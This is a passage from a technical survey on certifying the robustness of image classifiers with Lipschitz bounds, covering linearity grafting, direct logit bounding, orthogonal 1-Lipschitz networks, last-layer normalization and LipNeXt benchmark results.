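Han and Kim tighten local ℓ∞ Lipschitz constants by changing the network instead of the method that analyses it. Linear relaxations lose accuracy at unstable ReLUs, whose inputs can be negative or positive within the ball. Replacing such a ReLU with a linear function γv + ω, where v is the neuron's input and γ and ω are learned, removes the need for a relaxation at that neuron. Chen and colleagues introduced this technique, called linearity grafting, in 2022 to reduce the number of unstable neurons.

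The method starts with a network trained on adversarial examples. It works backward through the layers, scoring each neuron by its interval width times its largest absolute weight to a selected neuron in the next layer. In most layers it grafts the top-scoring 15%, chosen from the 80% most often unstable. Adversarial training then continues on the altered network, with an additional loss that discourages unstable neurons.

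Han and Kim tested four convolutional networks, the largest with 17 million parameters, on MNIST with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and on SVHN and CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2/255. They report that grafting lowered the ℓ∞ local constants to about the level of networks trained for certification.

Grafting with a slope of at most 1 can raise the true local constant, contrary to another claim in their theory. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its constant is 1. Both ReLUs are unstable around zero, and replacing each with a linear function of slope 1 gives 2x, whose constant is 2. A bound that treats the two ReLU slopes as independent is 2 both before and after grafting. Grafting can therefore close the gap between the bound and the true constant by making the function steeper, so only the bound on the finished network can show whether grafting helped.

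### Bounding the logits directly

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues object that anyone computing a local Lipschitz bound may as well bound the logits directly over the ball. They are right when both quantities are computed exactly, because the smallest logit gap in a ball of radius ε is at least the gap at the image minus ε times the local pair constant. A method that finds the smallest gap therefore certifies everything that the exact local constant certifies.

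The small network from the Jacobian example shows how large the difference can be. Its gap near x = 0 is 5 + 3|x|, which never falls below 5. The exact local constant is 3, so a Lipschitz certificate cannot exceed a radius of 5/3. Interval arithmetic on the gap itself certifies every radius below 5. Within R of zero, a is at least 0 and b is at least 5 − R, so the gap is at least 5 − R. The Lipschitz constant bounds how fast the gap can change but does not capture that the gap only increases away from the image.

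The Jacobian methods also need intervals for the neurons before they can bound any slopes, and once these intervals are known, bounding the logits takes little more computation. Entesari and colleagues note that for ReLU networks and ℓ1 or ℓ∞ distances, an integer program can find the exact distance to the decision boundary. Anyone with enough compute to solve that program has little reason to compute an exact local Lipschitz constant for the same image.

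The best reply is that a Lipschitz bound can be reused for nearby inputs, because it limits the change between any two points in the ball, not only changes from the centre. Suppose a pair bound of 4 holds within 0.5 of an image. A second image 0.2 away, with a gap of 0.8 to the same rival, is then safe from that rival within 0.8/4 = 0.2. Direct bounding would need a new calculation for the second image. Reuse matters for a controller that receives a stream of similar inputs, but much less for a test set of unrelated photographs.

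Shi and colleagues also used their bounds on the slopes to prove that a network's output always moves in the same direction as a given input, which a lower bound on a logit gap cannot prove.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to curvature certificates, because their heaviest computation is global and isn't repeated for each image. After training, each image needs only the gradients of its logits, which take one backward pass per class, and the result is a radius instead of a yes-or-no answer at one ε. The objection still applies when certifying a single image at a single radius, where direct bounding is usually the better use of computation.

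## One-Lipschitz networks: when the simple bound is already tight

The methods so far take a network whose layer product is too large and look for a smaller valid bound. The alternative is to choose the layers so that the layer product is nearly exact. The usual way is to build a 1-Lipschitz network from layers that each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Brau and colleagues describe this as by far the most common design for Lipschitz-bounded networks. If the last layer also has norm 1, the whole-network certificate is the margin divided by √2, which can be calculated without computing any norms.

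Dividing every weight matrix by its spectral norm makes a network 1-Lipschitz but does not guarantee that the bound is tight. In the first section's example, one layer triples the first coordinate and the next triples the second. Dividing each matrix by 3 brings the product of their spectral norms to 1, but together the layers shrink every vector to a third of its length, so the bound is still three times too large.

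### Layers that preserve length

An orthogonal matrix avoids this mismatch because it stretches all directions equally. It is a square matrix whose rows are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and it rotates or reflects its input without changing the input's length. Some activation functions also preserve length. MinMax either swaps two values or leaves them alone, and the absolute value either flips a sign or leaves it alone, so at any given input each acts as an orthogonal matrix. ReLU doesn't, because it replaces negative values with zero.

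Researchers first wanted these layers to keep gradients from shrinking during training. A layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can shrink the gradients passing backward through it but never enlarge them, so the early layers of a deep network can barely learn. Orthogonal layers with MinMax preserve the gradient's norm.

The same property makes the bound tight. Suppose all the layers before the last are of this kind, and let d = w_y − w_i be the difference between two last-layer rows. The gradient of the logit gap is d multiplied by a series of orthogonal matrices, so its length is ‖d‖ wherever it exists. The row-difference bound therefore equals the true Lipschitz constant of the gap, even in an arbitrarily small ball, and no local method can improve on it. The certified radius can still be smaller than the distance to the boundary, as it was for the gap of 5 + 3|x| in the previous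 section.

For layers that change the number of values, Luo and colleagues distinguish two cases, both with a Lipschitz constant of 1. A matrix with more columns than rows and orthonormal rows maps some input changes to zero but preserves the length of gradients passed back through it. A matrix with more rows than columns and orthonormal columns preserves every distance between inputs but can shrink gradients on the way back.

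Expanding layers therefore allow flat regions. For example, a first layer can copy x into two neurons, each scaled by 1/√2. The activation takes the absolute value of the first neuron only, and a second layer adds the two with weights of 1/√2. The output is (|x| + x)/2, which is ReLU(x). Every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the function is flat for negative x, where an exact local bound would be 0.

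Several formulas turn an unconstrained matrix into an orthogonal one. One uses the matrix exponential, I + A + A²/2 + …, which is orthogonal whenever A is skew-symmetric (its transpose is −A). Stopping the series early leaves a small error. In the networks of *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, by Singla, Singla and Feizi, each convolution had a norm of at most 1 + 2.42 × 10⁻⁶, so even 40 layers together had a Lipschitz constant below 1.0001.

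### Last-layer rows of unit length

If the last layer's rows are orthonormal, any two rows are √2 apart. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the row-difference certificate then gives the same radius as the whole-network certificate, margin/√2, and the runner-up is always the class that sets this radius.

Singla and colleagues argue that orthonormal rows make training harder when there are many classes. They reason that a row of fixed length can raise its class's logit only by changing direction, and that the other rows must then move to stay orthogonal, which disturbs what the network has learned about their classes. This is slightly overstated, because when there are more features than classes, a row can turn towards an unused direction without moving any other row. But it cannot turn towards or away from another class's row unless that row moves as well.

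Requiring the last layer's weight matrix to have orthonormal rows may have another drawback. Multiplying by such a matrix amounts to rotating the features and then reading off one coordinate per class. The weight vectors of any two classes are therefore equally far apart, whether the classes are two kinds of tree or a tree and a lorry.

Their remedy, last-layer normalization, divides each row by its length but leaves its direction free, so training can adjust the angles between decision boundaries. Since the earlier layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the row-difference certificate divides each logit gap by the distance between two unit rows. Two rows at an angle θ are 2·sin(θ/2) apart, which is 1 at 60 degrees and 1.41 at 90 degrees. Moving two rows closer together does not necessarily enlarge the certified radius, because the logit gap usually shrinks too.

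This design depends on using row differences because the spectral norm of a matrix with K unit rows can be as large as √K. For 100 classes that is 10, so the whole-network certificate could be up to ten times smaller than with orthonormal rows. The fixed row length also matters. When Singla and colleagues left the rows unconstrained, the rows often grew long and the certificates shrank, probably because longer rows scale up the logits, which lowers the cross-entropy without enlarging any radius.

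#### The ablation on 100 and 10 classes

They tested the change on CIFAR-100, which has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, using networks of eight depths. The table gives the results for four of those depths as percentages, with certified accuracy at 36/255.

| Layers | Clean, orthonormal rows | Clean, unit rows | Certified, orthonormal rows | Certified, unit rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
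| 5 | 42.7 | 45.9 | 27.9 | 31.9 |
| 15 | 42.9 | 47.7 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| 25 | 43.4 | 46.3 | 28.6 | 32.9 |
| 40 | 41.8 | 42.9 | 28.0 | 29.7 |

Certified accuracy rose at every depth, by 3.8 percentage points on average, and clean accuracy rose by 3.1. Clean accuracy doesn't depend on the certificate, so much of the gain in certified accuracy probably comes from a better classifier, which the row-difference certificate made it possible to certify.

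On CIFAR-10 they saw no significant gain and kept orthonormal rows for their main results, so the certificate there is margin/√2. The benefit was therefore larger with more classes. Their argument predicts this, because each row has to be at right angles to 99 others on CIFAR-100 but to only nine on CIFAR-10. Two datasets are weak evidence for a trend, and the difference could have other causes, since CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training images per class and its networks make far more errors. Training on 10, 30 and 100 classes drawn from CIFAR-100 would separate these explanations.

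The gain at 40 layers was small until Singla and colleagues also replaced MinMax with a Householder activation, which raised certified accuracy from 29.7% to 32.8%. This activation reflects a pair of values across a line if the pair lies on one side of it, and otherwise leaves the pair unchanged. MinMax is the special case where the line is fixed at 45 degrees, while in the Householder version the angle is learned. They prove that if a continuous, piecewise linear function preserves gradient length, its linear pieces in neighboring regions can differ only by such a reflection.

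They also rewarded large certificates directly, two years before CRM, by subtracting a multiple of margin/√2 from the loss for correctly classified images. On a 15-layer CIFAR-10 network, this raised certified accuracy at 108/255 from 31.1% to 35.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 76.4%. A 1-Lipschitz constraint makes the bound tight but doesn't make the margins large, and ordinary cross-entropy almost stops widening them once the loss is small.

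### Deleting neurons from an orthogonal layer

The local method of Huang and colleagues reduces a layer's norm by deleting the rows and columns of neurons that cannot change near an image. Deleting them from an orthogonal layer usually doesn't reduce its norm. If we keep r rows and c columns of an n-by-n orthogonal matrix, and r + c is larger than n, the remaining matrix still has spectral norm 1.

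The proof counts dimensions:

1. The input vectors that are zero in every deleted column form a space of dimension c. Because Q is invertible, it maps them to a space of outputs that also has dimension c.
2. The output vectors that are zero in every deleted row form a space of dimension r.
3. Both output spaces lie in n dimensions. Since r + c > n, they share a nonzero vector, so there is a unit vector v that uses only the kept columns and whose output Qv uses only the kept rows.
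4. Deleting the other rows and columns leaves v and Qv unchanged. Qv has length 1, so the remaining matrix has norm at least 1. Deletion cannot raise a norm, so it is exactly 1.

Deleting enough rows and columns from an orthogonal matrix can reduce its norm but doesn't always. For example, consider the 4-by-4 orthogonal matrix with rows ½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1). Its first three rows and first two columns form a submatrix with r + c = 5. This submatrix maps (1, 1)/√2 to (1/√2, 0, 1/√2), which has length 1, so the norm is still 1. Deleting the third row as well lowers r + c to 4 and the norm to 0.71. Deleting the second row instead also lowers r + c to 4, but the norm stays at 1.

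Huang and colleagues reported deleting more than 45% of the rows and columns in their networks. If a square orthogonal layer lost 45% of each, the remaining r rows and c columns would total 1.1n, and the norm would still be exactly 1. Deletion could lower the norm only if it removed, on average, at least half of the rows and columns. With MinMax or absolute-value activations, no neuron would even be provably constant without clipping.

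For rectangular layers with orthonormal rows or columns, the same argument works, but r + c must exceed the larger of the two dimensions, a condition that is easier to break. A layer with 4,096 inputs, 512 outputs and orthonormal rows is guaranteed to keep a norm of 1 only if we delete fewer than 512 columns, or 12.5%. If we choose such a layer at random and delete half its columns, the norm falls to about 0.91. Deletion can also shorten the differences between last-layer rows, since the last layer is usually rectangular.

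If a square layer is only nearly orthogonal, its norm can fall only slightly more, because the same vector v shows that the reduced norm is at least the layer's smallest singular value s. The proof treats each layer's norm separately, so it does not rule out gains, such as those on the flat half of the expanding example, from a method that follows changes through several layers.

### Training the layer product to be tight

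Orthogonal layers make the layer product a tight bound by construction. In *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead train the network to make the bound tight, by adding a multiple of the layer product to the loss. They start from three reasons why a layer product can be loose, and choose the architecture and the loss to remove each one.

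The first reason is dead neurons. The function ReLU(−1000·ReLU(1000x)) is zero for every x, but the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants is a million. Activations that have no flat regions prevent this.

The second is biases. The function ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 1) is always zero, while ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) has slope 1 between −1 and 1. The two networks differ only in their biases, so a bound that ignores biases gives the same value for both. The layer product is 2. LipLT gives 1, which is exact for the second function but too large for the first. More elaborate global bounds, including the semidefinite programs, also ignore biases.

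The third is weight matrices that stretch some directions much more than others. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and the next halves it. Together they leave the input unchanged, but the layer product is 2. For a network of linear layers that has to reproduce its input, Kuang and colleagues prove that the layer product reaches its minimum of 1 exactly when every matrix is a multiple of an orthogonal one. Penalizing the product therefore favours orthogonal matrices without requiring them. In a network with more parameters than it needs, training can often reduce the bound without changing the function. The theorem covers only linear networks, and the evidence for nonlinear ones is experimental.

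An activation that turns each value v into the pair (cos v, sin v) removes the effect of biases. The squares of the slopes, −sin v and cos v, add up to 1, so the pair always moves at the same speed as v. The next weight matrix can also absorb any bias, by the angle-addition formulas.

On MNIST, they trained a network to 98% accuracy and showed that its Lipschitz constant lies between 5.5 and 6. The upper figure is the layer product, and the lower one comes from a search for two inputs with a large ratio of output change to input change. The bound is therefore at most about 9% too large. They cite earlier upper bounds of 50 to 500 for networks of similar accuracy. In the ordinary MNIST network that Tsuzuku and colleagues measured, the bound was too large by a factor of roughly 40.

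The 9% limits only how much a better global bound on the whole logit vector could improve certification. Pair bounds could gain more if the logits share a component, and local bounds could also gain more. Even with a constant of 6, certifying an MNIST image at radius 1.58 requires a margin of 13.4. MNIST is an easy dataset, so the result is little evidence of whether the product stays this tight in deep networks for photographs.

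In a revised version of the paper, Kuang and colleagues built their networks so that the logits have no shared component. The networks output nine scores for the ten digits, and a fixed length-preserving matrix turns these into ten logits that always sum to zero. The researchers also adjusted the penalty weight during training, multiplying it every 200 steps by the ratio of the current bound to a target.

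They then compared training losses at ten targets between 10 and 100. Their network had the lowest loss at the seven largest targets, and a residual 1-Lipschitz design had the lowest at the three smallest. Test accuracy differed little between methods, ranging from 98.05% to 98.79%.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

The highest certified accuracies in recent comparisons come from networks built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained such networks with up to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier ones had fewer than 100 million.

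Earlier methods recompute an orthogonal matrix from free parameters at every training step. LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrix and multiplies it by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix at each update. Because the updates are small, a few terms of the exponential's power series are enough, which adds at most five matrix multiplications. A singular value decomposition removes the accumulated error once per epoch.

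LipNeXt also replaces convolutions with shifts. Hu and colleagues show that when the grid of weights is much smaller than the image, a convolution on a single channel preserves all lengths only if exactly one weight is nonzero and that weight is 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the channel, and flips its sign if the weight is −1. Each LipNeXt block therefore rotates the channels, shifts some of them by one position, rotates them back, applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of some of the results.

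The table gives the best LipNeXt result for each setting, in percent. The last column shows the best earlier result that Hu and colleagues list under the same data conditions. "Generated" means that training also used synthetic images from a diffusion model.

| Dataset | Radius | Clean | Certified | Best earlier certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-10, generated | 36/255 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 78.3 |
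| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 57.4 | 44.1 | 40.2 |
| CIFAR-100, generated | 36/255 | 63.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 45.5 | 35.0 | 29.0 |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 | 37.6 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 | 14.2 |

Much of LipNeXt's lead on CIFAR-10 comes from size. With 64 million parameters and no generated images, it certified 71.2% at radius 36/255, only 0.6 points more than BRONet, an orthogonal convolutional network of similar size from 2025. With 256 million parameters, certified accuracy rose to 73.2% at 36/255 but fell from 45.9% to 43.3% at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute such drops to overfitting on a small dataset, which generated images reduce. AOL had certified 49.0% at the larger radius, but with much lower clean accuracy.

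LipNeXt's leads on ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet are also less clear than they look in the table. On ImageNet, BRONet certified 40.7% when trained with generated images, half a point less than LipNeXt certified without them. On Tiny-ImageNet, the code repository for the Linear ResNet lists 37.0%, above LipNeXt's 35.0%. That network probably used generated images, since the ImageNet network in the same repository did.

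None of this requires a local bound. LipNeXt treats each rival class as a two-class problem, computes a radius for each, and takes the smallest, so its certificate has the form of a pair certificate. The main text does not specify whether the bound for each pair is √2 or the distance between the two classes' last-layer rows. The distance is more likely, because training uses the EMMA loss, which has a separate bound for each rival. If the last-layer rows are orthonormal, both choices give the same radius.

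Training is fast for networks of this size. On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. A strict certificate would have to account for this rounding, because a matrix with rounded entries is only approximately orthogonal.

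### What the constraint may cost

A tight bound helps little if the constraint that makes it tight prevents the network from learning a good classifier. Huang and colleagues argued that training with a loose bound over-regularizes a network. The same objection applies to requiring the layer product to equal the true Lipschitz constant, since this excludes networks that a better bound would certify.

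The objection is correct for ReLU networks. A ReLU network with a layer product of 1 cannot represent |x|, but LipLT certifies a constant of 1 for the ReLU network that represents it. LipLT's 9.5-point gain over the layer product in the CRM ablation is consistent with this.

With the absolute value as the activation, a single neuron represents |x| with a layer product of 1, which is already tight. The slopes of the absolute value range from −1 to 1, so the linear part that LipLT splits off is zero and the LipLT bound equals the layer product.

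Changing the activation doesn't remove every drawback. In the revised version of their paper, Kuang and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a few numbers and then reconstruct it, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Networks with normalized layers and MinMax reconstructed MNIST digits about as well as principal component analysis, a purely linear method. Networks with sine and cosine pairs had errors 12% to 24% lower under the same limit. Each comparison used one random seed, and reconstruction is a different task from classification. Still, the results suggest that two designs with the same certified constant can differ considerably in what they learn.

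Last-layer normalization is the most direct evidence that a refined bound can recover some of this loss in classification. It relaxes the constraint on the last layer, uses the differences between that layer's rows to bound the margin, and gains 3.8 points on CIFAR-100. No experiment has yet relaxed the earlier layers of a large 1-Lipschitz network and certified the result with a finer bound.

Larger networks are also more accurate under the same constraint. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet at radius 1, widening LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% and clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%. Increasing its depth from 32 to 128 blocks, at a width of 2,048, raised certified accuracy by less than one percentage point.

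Training for larger certificates can also lower clean accuracy. The two-billion-parameter network classified 57.0% of ImageNet images correctly when trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. Both versions satisfy the same Lipschitz constraint, so the architecture does not explain the 16-point difference.
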